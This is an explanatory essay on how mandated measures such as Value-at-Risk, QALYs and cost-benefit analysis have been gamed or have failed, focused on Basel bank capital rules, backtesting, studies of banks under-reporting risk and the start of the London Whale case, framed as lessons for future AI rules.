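# What happened when regulators mandated a single quantitative method, and what it means for AI rules

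## What is a mandated quantitative method, and why do governments want one?

A mandated quantitative method is a way of calculating something that a law or regulator requires and attaches consequences to. It produces a number, called the measure, which stands in for the target outcome, something the regulator cares about that is harder to observe. Often the rule also sets a threshold, a value of the measure at which the consequence changes. In a driving theory test, the score is the measure, safe driving is the target outcome and the pass mark is the threshold.

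Three such methods have been in force for decades. Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a set period. Since the late 1990s bank supervisors have used it to work out how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank must hold against its trading. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether England's health service should fund new medicines, compares a treatment's added cost with the QALYs it adds. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the effects of a rule or project in money, discounted to the present, to see whether the benefits exceed the costs. US presidents have required federal agencies to use it for major regulations since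 1981. Legislators have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence that also depend on a single number, and the older methods are the best record of how such rules tend to work out.

### Four degrees of mandate

Some mandates are much stricter than others. The strictest make the decision depend on the number. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian of science Theodore Porter (1996) describes an early case, the US Flood Control Act of 1936. Congress could authorise a flood-control project only if the Army Corps of Engineers, which built federal dams and waterways, found that its ratio of benefits to costs was greater than one. A ratio of 0.9 ended a project, but politicians could still argue over whether to approve one with a ratio of 1.4.

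A number can also create a presumption while leaving the decision to people. NICE normally recommends a medicine whose cost per QALY falls below its threshold. Above the threshold, the committee needs further reasons to recommend one, and it sometimes finds them, for instance in the severity of the disease.

A looser mandate requires someone to report the number but lets others decide what to make of it. American company accounts, for example, give shareholders audited figures in standard categories, generally without the auditor's opinion on whether the firm is sound. Porter remarks that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. Cost-benefit analysis in US regulation often works the same way. The agency must calculate and publish the costs and benefits, but when the statute behind a rule sets a different test, the agency must follow that test.

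In the remaining arrangement, the regulated party writes part of the method itself. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) examines VaR rules under which regulators fixed the probability at 99%, the holding period at ten days and the minimum run of data at one year, but banks with supervisors' approval could build the statistical model themselves. This arrangement is compatible with a strict mandate, and banking combined the two, since the bank's own model produced the number that determined how much capital it had to hold. That combination gives the regulated party a strong reason to lower the number and the means to do it.

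### The case for a mandate

Income tax is a useful test case because hardly anyone wants to abolish its rules. Porter imagines a tax law that only asked citizens to pay their fair share. People would dwell on their hardships, or on the good they already do for society in other ways. A body of experts, "accountant-kings", could instead tell each person what to pay. Porter concedes that they might do better than the rules, but practice would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the authorities of being arbitrary. So a defender of mandated methods can accept that a good expert sometimes beats the formula and still think a public authority should use it.

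Governments want a single method partly so that they can compare options. A health service that pays for one medicine has less left for another, and without a common scale it cannot tell what it gave up. Governments also want consistency. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter describes the hope that any two experts would reach the same result.

Perhaps the most serious argument is that a mandated method protects against favouritism, which can do harm even when no one intends it. In the interview, Porter gives the example of a welfare office where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may respond to the suffering of people near them. Such a system is worst for applicants whom others see as different.

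A decision based on a calculation is also much easier to check than one based on an official's judgement, because an outsider can ask for the inputs and repeat the calculation.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argued that officials adopt rules of calculation when others distrust them and they are too exposed to insist on their own judgement. His chapter on the Army Corps of Engineers, *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes how people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so it had little need of standard methods. That changed around 1940. Electricity companies, which regarded public dams as creeping socialism, complained that the engineers had ignored how power consumption varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with canals, demanded to know how the Corps sampled freight traffic and what it assumed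 about interest rates. According to Porter, these opponents seldom won, but they forced the Corps to spell out its methods.

A dispute over the Kings River in California showed that the mandate had not settled how to calculate costs and benefits. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, both wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive based the choice of agency on the balance between irrigation and flood control benefits, but each agency had its own cost-benefit method, and the two gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. Afterwards the agencies moved towards uniform methods, supervised by the Bureau of the Budget, and recruited academic economists to apply them.

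Porter does not advocate this. He treats strict rule-following as a sign of weakness in a profession, and he notes that many acts of judgement survive under the appearance of routine computation. American accountants fought standardisation in the 1920s, arguing that numbers alone often mislead and need interpretation. They largely lost, because regulators feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in the accounts. Porter's argument explains why agencies adopt rules of calculation and why the public might accept the resulting decisions. It does not establish that the rules led the Corps to build better dams, which defenders of mandates sometimes overlook.

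### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

Tax also shows what goes wrong. Accountants find and exploit loopholes, the tax authority writes new regulations to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in those. In the 1970s three scholars described versions of this problem, and people now often treat their claims as interchangeable.

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the sharp rise in inflation would have disturbed them anyway. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns affected the measures that central banks had chosen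 as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed, half in jest, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He refers readers to Goodhart (1984) for the original wording.

Goodhart calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. One weakness in the evidence is that part of the pattern would have appeared even if nobody had reacted to the targets. When a central bank picks the series with the best past record, that record is probably partly due to luck, so the series tends to do worse afterwards.

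Later versions of Goodhart's law are blunter. The best known comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good one as soon as people turn it into a target. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, records that she was writing about examination performance. Daníelsson's version is that any statistical relationship *will* break down when used for policy. Both drop Goodhart's "tend to", which matters to a regulator because a measure that gets somewhat worse under pressure may still be worth having.

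Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the problem through his work on evaluating social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate, and the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the most lenient treatment. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

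Economists usually compared policies by fitting an equation to past data, then changing its policy terms and leaving the fitted coefficients alone. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas raised a theoretical objection to this procedure. He argued that the coefficients summarise decisions people made based on the policy they expected, so if the policy changes, people decide differently and the coefficients change.

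His inflation example shows how. In a simplified form of his model,

output = normal output + *a* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is constant, and the data show a reliable link in which each extra point of inflation goes with *a* more units of output. If a government tries to exploit this link by permanently raising inflation five points, people will come to expect the extra five points. The gap between actual and expected inflation will average zero again, and output will return to where it started. The equation may have forecast very well until then, but Lucas stressed that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. By the same reasoning, a measure's good record before anyone mandated it is weak support for mandating it.

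A hypothetical case may help to distinguish the three. A health ministry orders ambulance services to reach 90% of calls within eight minutes. If Goodhart's law holds, response times will become a less reliable guide to survival. If Campbell's law holds, the target will also damage the service itself, as when dispatchers send a motorcycle to meet the eight-minute limit while the patient waits for a stretcher. The Lucas critique applies to the ministry's estimate of how many lives each minute saves, because the estimate relies on data from before the target changed how crews behave.

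The Lucas critique can apply even when no one cheats and there is no target. Goodhart considers his own law somewhat more general because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation.

Lucas's argument also partly supports mandates. He thought outsiders could hope to predict people's responses only when policy followed rules that everyone understood. On this view, a published method, unlike a series of unexplained decisions, at least gives the regulator a chance to learn how people react to it.

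### How people respond to a measure

Six kinds of response recur in banking, medicine and regulation. To compare them, imagine that a city charges delivery firms for every van that exceeds 70 decibels in an approved test. The goal is to let residents sleep.

- Altering inputs: a firm fits soft tyres for the test and removes them afterwards.
- Choosing a favourable model: the city accepts three formulas for averaging the noise, and the firm tries all three and files the lowest result.
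- Redesigning the product to suit the measure: a manufacturer builds a van that is quiet at the test speed and as loud as ever at other speeds.
- Clustering at a threshold: most new vans come out at 69 decibels and hardly any at 60.
- Moving activity out of scope: the rule covers vans, so the firm switches to motorcycles.
- Lobbying to change the method: the trade association asks the city to move the microphone from five metres to ten.

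Gaming means improving the measure without improving the target outcome, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Several of these responses may or may not be gaming. Residents have gained if the vans now at 69 decibels used to make 74, but they have lost if the vans used to make 62 and manufacturers let them get louder. The cluster looks the same either way. The trade association may even be right about the microphone. To tell which responses are gaming, the city needs evidence about sleep that does not come from the test.

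Economists can calculate the first response exactly under simple assumptions. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest past data and then publishes it. People who want a high score alter their inputs, at a cost that rises with the square of the alteration. Each person does best by shifting an input by its weight in the formula divided by a cost parameter. With a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, everyone shifts the input by 0.5, which raises each score by 1 and costs each person 0.5. A statistician who foresees this can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting 1 from every score. Everyone still bears the 0.5 cost, because anyone who stopped altering the input would score 1 too low.

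The shift grows with the weight, which is a reason for caution about rules that rely on a single quantity. The repair depends on knowing what manipulation costs and on that cost being the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which the cost varies between people and the bias cannot be eliminated. A flat deduction then penalises those who cannot or will not manipulate.

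### Honest error

A measure can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. Daníelsson ran standard VaR models on 1990s prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with no bank's capital at stake. He counted the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast and divided by the number that a 99% forecast should allow. A perfect model scores 1, and he treated 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. One widely used type of model, which assumes normally distributed shocks, scored between 0.37 and 2.18 depending on the asset and the length of data used. Over 2,500 trading days, when 25 such losses should occur, those scores correspond to between about 9 and about 55 losses. Every method he tried overstated the risk of bonds and understated the risk of Microsoft shares.

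Honest errors can make a measure too high or too low, while gaming pushes it in the direction that suits the firm reporting it. The direction of errors across many firms is therefore an imperfect clue to whether they are gaming the measure. It is imperfect because honest error also makes gaming easier. If several respectable models give widely different answers for the same portfolio, a bank can choose the one that gives the lowest figure and defend every step of the calculation.

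## How does a Value-at-Risk rule set a bank's capital?

The 1988 Basel Accord set minimum capital for banks, mainly against credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors then from twelve countries, wrote the accord. The Committee's agreements take effect when national regulators write them into their own rules. By the early 1990s large banks also faced substantial market risk, the risk of losing money when interest rates, share prices, exchange rates or commodity prices move. The Committee's *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* (1993) proposed that banks hold capital against that risk too.

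### From fixed charges to banks' own models

Under the 1993 proposal, the regulator would set fixed percentage charges for every bank to apply. The Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), which brought VaR into the capital rules, includes a later version of this method as an option for banks without an approved model. To cover the risk of a traded bond's issuer getting into trouble, a bank held no capital against government debt, between 0.25% and 1.6% of the value of a sound company's bond, depending on its maturity, and 8% of the value of other bonds. It then calculated separate charges for general movements in interest rates, shares, currencies and commodities, and added all the charges together.

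Banks complained that fixed charges took too little account of diversification and gave them little reason to measure risk better, the Committee recounted in *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995). Many said that their own models were far more accurate and that they would have to run two systems side by side.

To examine the models, the Committee gave fifteen banks the same portfolio of about 350 positions in the second half of 1994 and asked each for its VaR. The answers differed widely, partly because of ambiguities in how banks entered the portfolio and partly because some banks treated options more crudely than others. After the Committee had allowed for both, only slightly more than half of the answers were close together. Some banks had used a few months of past prices and others several years. They also had different ways of combining the risks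 of, say, shares and currencies.

The Committee found the study reassuring enough to go ahead. That seems generous, because the study could show whether the fifteen models agreed with each other but not whether they were right. The Committee required at least a year of price data largely because the study had shown how much the choice of period mattered.

Supervisors had their own reasons to prefer models. In *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), who both worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued that models would make capital match each bank's actual risks more closely and change with them. They also thought that a bank that used its model to run its trading would want it to be accurate. The 1995 proposal weakens this argument because it let banks use different settings for capital than for their own risk management. The Basel Committee was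 concerned that the rule might favour less rigorous assumptions.

The industry welcomed the 1995 proposal. The head of the Bankers Roundtable, a trade association, called it "a great step forward" in American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk*. Banks still wanted looser terms and got some. The Basel Committee had planned to make them add up the VaR figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, as if the worst happened in all four at once. The final version let a bank assume that gains in one would partly offset losses in another, if its supervisor trusted the statistics.

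American regulators went further than the Committee and made models compulsory. Under their final rule, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (Federal Register, 1996), any bank whose trading activity reached $1 billion or 10% of its assets had to use its own VaR model from January 1998. Hendricks and Hirtle counted seventeen commercial banks over either threshold at the end of 1996, which together held nearly 98% of the trading positions of US commercial banks.

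### How a bank calculates VaR

VaR is a quantile, a point that cuts off a given share of a distribution. If *L* is the portfolio's loss over the period, then

99% VaR = the smallest amount *x* for which the probability that *L* exceeds *x* is at most 1%.

The 1996 rules let banks choose how to calculate VaR. In historical simulation, a bank takes today's portfolio and works out what it would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 250 trading days. One per cent of 250 is 2.5, so at most two losses can be larger than the 99% VaR, which is therefore the third-largest loss. Another method assumes that results follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. If a portfolio's daily results have a standard deviation of $10 million, its one-day VaR is $23.3 million.

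The capital rule required a VaR for ten trading days, because in a bad market a bank may be unable to sell its positions quickly. Estimating that directly takes a lot of data. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to locate a one-in-a-hundred event, and Daníelsson thought a bank would need at least 3,000 days of prices. The Committee therefore let banks multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If each day's result is independent of the others and equally variable, their variances add, so ten days have ten times the variance of one day and √10 times the standard deviation. Multiplying the one-day VaR of $23.3 million by √10 gives a ten-day VaR of $73.7 million.

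Real markets do not meet these conditions, since turbulent days tend to come together. According to Daníelsson, a ten-day VaR of 1.5 or six times the daily figure was as plausible as one of 3.16 times. Risk managers told him that they understood the problem but used the shortcut anyway because regulators demanded a ten-day number. The shortcut works particularly badly for options, because their value does not move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset. The Committee first intended to forbid it for options, then allowed it for a transitional period.

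### From VaR to capital

On any day, a bank's required capital for general market risk was the larger of two amounts:

- the previous day's VaR
- the average VaR over the last 60 trading days, times a multiplier of at least 3.

A bank with a steady VaR of $100 million thus needed $300 million. If it then doubled its risk overnight, raising its VaR to $200 million, the 60-day average would rise only to $101.7 million and the requirement to $305 million. If VaR stayed at the new level, the requirement would take 60 trading days to reach $600 million. The previous day's VaR would set the requirement only if it jumped above about $310 million, and Hendricks and Hirtle expected that to happen rarely, if ever. The average kept the requirement stable, as the Committee wanted, but made it slow to respond when a bank took on more risk.

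The multiplier was the most controversial part of the rule. Many of the banks that wrote to the American regulators asked for a minimum of one, and some argued that an accurate model needed no multiplier at all. The Committee replied in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) that extreme price movements are more common than the normal distribution implies and that volatility can change abruptly, so past prices may mislead. It added that models usually used end-of-day positions, so they missed risks that traders took on and closed during the day, and that capital also had to cover losses that accumulated over much longer than ten days.

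Hendricks and Hirtle added that even a perfect model would need a multiplier. If capital equalled the ten-day 99% VaR, a bank could expect trading losses to use it all up roughly every four years, which is far too often, especially if many banks hold similar positions. Regulators could have asked for a 99.999% VaR instead, but there are hardly any observations of losses that extreme, so the estimate would only have looked precise.

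All this supports a multiplier above one, but not three in particular. Hendricks and Hirtle reported that banks' trading results and stress tests supported the figure, but they did not show the numbers. Daníelsson called it arbitrary. Not everyone outside the banks thought it was too high. In American Banker's *Debate*, an analyst at the rating agency Standard & Poor's argued that a standard based on VaR would underestimate the capital banks needed. Some judgement was probably unavoidable, since nobody can calculate a safety margin against events that have never occurred. But as a result, two-thirds of the capital in the example above came from a number the Committee chose.

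Hendricks and Hirtle estimated from the annual reports of five large American banking groups that the new charge would raise total required capital by only 1.5% to 7.5%. Some banks might need less capital than before, because the rule removed traded bonds and shares from the older credit-risk charges.

### Backtesting

A bank that reported a lower VaR needed less capital, so the Committee set out a way to check the model against actual results in *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank compares its trading result with the one-day 99% VaR it calculated the evening before. A loss larger than the VaR is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions. Every quarter the bank counts the exceptions from the past twelve months, and the count helps determine the multiplier.

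| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital if average VaR is $100 million | Chance that an accurate model has this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $300 million | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $340 million | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $350 million | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $365 million | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $375 million | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $385 million | 0.1% |
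| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $400 million | under 0.1% |

Seven exceptions therefore cost this bank an extra $65 million of capital.

The Committee rejected a single pass mark because no count reliably separates good models from bad ones. An accurate model falls outside the green zone by chance about 11% of the time. If losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. In the yellow zone, the multiplier went up unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, it was meant to go up automatically, with exemptions only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change across whole markets.

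The Basel Committee chose the increases to offset the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the bank is reporting a 98% VaR instead of a 99% VaR. Under a normal distribution, the 99% figure is 1.14 times as large, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. The other increases follow the same reasoning, with some allowance for extreme losses being more common than the normal distribution implies.

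As a result, the increase corrects for the understated VaR more than it punishes the bank. A bank whose true VaR is $100 million but whose model produces the 97% figure, about $81 million under a normal distribution, should expect seven or eight exceptions a year. With seven, it needs about $295 million of capital, slightly less than the $300 million it would need with an accurate model. Because the multiplier is capped at four, a bank that reported half its true VaR would need only $200 million. Deterring deliberate under-reporting therefore depended mostly on the threat that supervisors could withdraw approval of a bad model.

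The test also depended on what counted as the day's result. Actual profits include fees, which can shrink a loss and hide an exception, and the effects of trading during the day, which can create an exception. The Committee urged banks to be able to calculate a second, hypothetical result, as if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. Almost everyone who commented on the American proposal preferred actual results, and some objected to the cost of producing hypothetical ones.

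### Losses beyond the VaR level

VaR marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but doesn't measure how bad they get. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) point out that an asset with a VaR of $1 million might have a maximum loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million. The capital formula triples the VaR, so two portfolios with those maximum losses would each require $3 million of capital, which is almost three times the worst loss on the first and 3% of the worst loss on the second.

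Backtesting counted each exception once, whatever its size, so it did little to distinguish a bank whose losses slightly exceeded its Value-at-Risk from one whose losses far exceeded it. Supervisors could consider the size of exceptions when deciding how to respond to a bank in the yellow zone, but size did not affect which zone the bank was in. Banks also had to run stress tests to estimate their losses in, for example, a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. Supervisors and managers received the results, but they were not used in the capital formula.

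VaR can also rank two portfolios by risk in the wrong order. Daníelsson gives an example from the mathematician Marco Avellaneda. Each of 100 different bonds costs $100 and has an independent 1% chance of default. A bond that defaults loses the whole $100, and any other earns $2. A diversified investor buys one of each bond, and a concentrated investor buys 100 units of a single bond. Both spend $10,000 and gain $98 on average.

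If *k* bonds default, the diversified investor's result is 200 − 102*k* dollars.

| Defaults | Diversified investor's result | Chance of this many defaults or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gain of $200 | 36.6% |
| 1 | gain of $98 | 73.6% |
| 2 | loss of $4 | 92.1% |
| 3 | loss of $106 | 98.2% |

Covering 95% of outcomes means allowing for up to three defaults, so the diversified portfolio's 95% VaR is $106. The concentrated investor has a 99% chance of gaining $200 and a 1% chance of losing all $10,000. The 95% VaR is therefore minus $200, which represents a gain. By VaR, the concentrated portfolio is safer, even though it has a 1% chance of total loss and the diversified investor would lose everything only if all 100 bonds defaulted.

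Capital rules used a 99% level, but raising the level only changes the default probabilities at which the problem appears. If each bond has a 0.9% chance of default, the concentrated portfolio still shows a gain of $200 and the diversified one a loss of $208. A small increase in the estimated chance of default, to 1.1%, raises the VaR of the portfolio that looked safer to $10,000.

The example also shows that the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. At 95%, each bond has a VaR of minus $2, so the 100 VaRs sum to minus $200, but the VaR of the 100 bonds together is $106. A bank that adds up the VaRs of its trading desks therefore cannot be sure that its overall VaR is no higher than the total. Daníelsson and colleagues note that this cannot happen when returns follow a normal distribution or certain similar ones. Daníelsson allowed that the flaw might not be serious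 in practice, because far enough into the extremes VaR ranks risky projects in the same order as expected shortfall (the average loss beyond the VaR level), which has since replaced VaR in the Basel standard, but he left open whether 99% is far enough.

Fixed charges would have worked only a little better for Avellaneda's bonds. If the bonds fell into the 8% category, the charge for issuer risk would have been $800 for either investor. The investor with the concentrated portfolio would have had to hold at least some capital, but no more than the investor with the diversified one.

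## How did banks lower their reported risk?

Suppose a bank's true VaR is 100 but its model gives 80. In the green zone of backtesting, where the multiplier is 3, the bank holds 240 in capital instead of 300. Exceptions raise the multiplier, but the bank's requirement doesn't exceed 300 until it has nine exceptions, when it reaches 308.

If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank should expect about eight exceptions a year, enough for the higher multiplier to cancel the saving. But the bank needs less capital from the day it reports the lower figure, and the multiplier rises only after exceptions accumulate. By then the bank may have rebuilt its capital or found investors willing to supply it on better terms. It may also be lucky, with about a 60% chance of eight exceptions or fewer.

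A bank in the yellow zone may have to hold extra capital. Supervisors may also ask for detailed data on its trading, demand a new model or, in extreme cases, make the bank use the regulator's fixed charges instead.

*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) examines whether the penalties are strong enough. In its theoretical model, the bank knows its risk but the regulator sees only what the bank reports, so the bank tells the truth only if the penalty it expects outweighs the capital it would save by underreporting its risk. How well the penalties work depends on how much banks dislike the chance of a penalty. Sizova concludes that the Basel penalties suit banks that are more cautious than real ones. In data on 19 banks from 2002 to 2016, the penalties gave banks only a weak incentive to improve their models.

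### Exceptions at banks short of capital

Outsiders cannot observe a bank's true VaR, so researchers look for signs of under-reporting in the bank's later losses. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) does this using the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Its main data cover 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) between 2002 and 2013.

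Banks overstated their risk in calm years and badly understated it during the financial crisis. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks' overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but they averaged only 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, against 1.52 in 2007–2009.

Models that rely on past prices can understate risk without any dishonesty, because prices from a calm year give little warning of a turbulent one. Begley and colleagues therefore asked whether banks had more exceptions when they were short of capital and had most to gain from a low VaR. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. So if banks report honestly and their models are accurate, those short of capital should have no more exceptions than others.

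The researchers compared each bank with its own average, so that a bank whose modellers were always poor would not distort the result. They also adjusted for anything that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' money) as a share of its assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, an increase of more than twice the overall average. One standard deviation is a big difference here, equal to a fall in equity from 6% of assets to about 3.7%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

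Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower reported a VaR about 20% too low, as in the example above. The market-risk charge of the banks they studied averaged $1.67 billion in 2008, and a fifth of that is about $330 million.

This pattern could also arise innocently, if some banks were less prepared for the crisis than others and their models failed just as losses were reducing their equity. To distinguish this from deliberate under-reporting, the researchers looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones, where the incentive changes abruptly but the quality of a bank's model should not.

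Because backtesting counts exceptions over a year, a bank with three or fewer in the previous three quarters could expect to finish the next quarter in the green zone. It had good reason to be careful, because entering the yellow zone would bring extra scrutiny and raise its multiplier from 3 to 3.4. A bank with four to eight exceptions was probably heading for the yellow zone anyway, where each further exception added less to the multiplier. Banks with four to seven past exceptions averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, almost five times the 0.50 averaged by banks with two or three. The researchers found no similar difference when they ran the same test at other points, where the rules did not change.

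This is clever, but only 24 of the 445 bank-quarters in this part of the study were in the yellow group. Exceptions also tend to cluster because turbulent markets last for a while, and a bank with five recent exceptions is more likely to have a bad model than a bank with two. With so few observations, it is hard to tell a jump at the boundary from a steep slope. Allowing for differences between banks and between quarters shrank the gap between the yellow and green groups from about two exceptions to a little over one.

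The main result also depends on including the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept their controls for bank and quarter, they could no longer distinguish the effect of low equity from zero. Their study is fairly good evidence that weak banks under-reported risk in the crisis, when accurate figures mattered most, but it gives little reason to think they did so in ordinary years. The very low number of exceptions in calm years may even count in favour of the penalties, since banks in the green zone had an incentive to report cautiously.

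A bank's reported VaR normally rises after share prices have been volatile. The study found that it rose less when the bank was short of equity, which suggests that such banks used their freedom over the model's assumptions to lower their reported risk. This result was statistically weaker than the study's others.

### Choosing a convenient model

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined those assumptions directly in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*. They collected what 17 large banks disclosed about their VaR models between 2002 and 2019 and compared three choices that the rules left open.

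One choice was how to generate the range of possible results. Many banks used historical simulation, which replays past market movements. Others used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random market movements from a statistical model. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported VaR figures 10% to 30% higher, depending on the statistical controls. Banks that scaled up a one-day VaR reported figures at least 13% higher than those that estimated the ten-day VaR directly. Banks that used more than the minimum year of past prices reported a VaR about 50% higher, but only one bank changed its policy on this during the period, so the estimate comes from comparing different banks.

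The choices that produced a lower VaR had no economically significant effect on a bank's chance of a penalty. For example, banks that did not use Monte Carlo had more exceptions, but exceptions were so rare outside the crisis that a bank could have considerably more and still stay in the green zone. Banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices.

The pattern was different for larger model changes, which needed a supervisor's approval. Mariathasan and colleagues counted 252 such changes, of which roughly 60% lowered the bank's capital requirement. But banks with low equity were no more likely than others to get approval for a change that lowered their requirement. The researchers suggest that weak banks asked more often and that supervisors rejected some of their requests. They had no data on rejected requests, so this is a guess.

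*Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the paper, finds that banks using a less conservative simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator. This makes it less likely, at least for simulation methods, that banks picked a different method because it suited their business.

Studies of this kind compare banks that hold different portfolios. To avoid this, the Basel Committee gave banks identical portfolios to model, as it had in 1994. Fifteen banks modelled them in 2012 for the Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013). In June 2013, seventeen banks modelled a wider set that included more complex products for a second report with the same title, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013).

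In the second exercise, the capital required for the most diversified portfolio ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another, a threefold difference for the same holdings. This was nearly two decades after the first test of this kind. The total included newer charges for stressed markets and for defaults, which banks also calculated with their own models. Some supervisors had set higher multipliers than others, but the range stayed the same when the Committee set them all to 3.

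The length of the price history made a large difference to VaR, as Mariathasan and colleagues also found. The choice between historical and Monte Carlo simulation did not make a large difference. The Basel Committee did not treat this as conclusive because it had only seventeen banks, but it is a reason for caution about the 10% to 30% effect. The Committee also recalculated each bank's VaR using the same data period, scaling and method of reading off the 99% point. This removed only about a third of the variation. The rest arose because banks had calculated different past profits and losses for the same portfolio.

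The exercises show how much room banks had to choose a low figure, but not whether they used that room, because the Committee did not try to decide which models were right and no bank's actual capital depended on its answer. The Committee also regarded some diversity among models as healthy.

### Changing the portfolio to suit the measure

A bank can also lower its VaR through trades, without changing its model. Daníelsson describes a way to do this with put options, which pay their owner when an asset's price falls below a set level. The bank buys options that cover losses somewhat smaller than its current VaR, and sells options that require it to pay when losses exceed that VaR.

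A simplified example shows why this works. A bank has a 1.5% chance of losing 100, a 0.5% chance of losing 200, and otherwise breaks even. Its 99% VaR is 100. It buys protection that refunds any loss beyond 80, and pays for this by selling protection against losses beyond 100. Because losses beyond 100 are rare, the protection it sells is cheap, so at fair prices it has to sell 1.8 times as much as it buys.

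| Chance | Loss before the trade | Bank receives | Bank pays out | Loss after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 120 | 180 | 260 |

The VaR falls from 100 to 80 and the capital requirement from 300 to 240, but the worst loss rises from 200 to 260. The bank's average profit is unchanged at fair prices, though dealing costs would reduce it.

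This bank reports its VaR accurately. Its losses exceed 80 on only 0.5% of days, so backtesting would reveal no problem, and Daníelsson points out that the trade is within the rules. The trade works because VaR depends on a single point of the distribution. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, would rise from 150 to 170 in this example, so the trade would not lower a requirement based on that measure. Daníelsson presents the trade as a theoretical possibility and gives no example of a bank making it.

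### The London Whale

In early 2012, traders in the London office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, made bets so big that they moved world credit markets. The press called the trader behind them the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the events from nearly 90,000 documents and from recorded calls and messages. The bank cooperated, but the main traders and their managers in London declined interviews.

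The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office, which invested $350 billion of the bank's surplus deposits. They ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend. Banks usually do this by selling risky holdings. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, sent his superiors a plan for a $13 billion reduction, of which $7 billion would come from changing models and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio.

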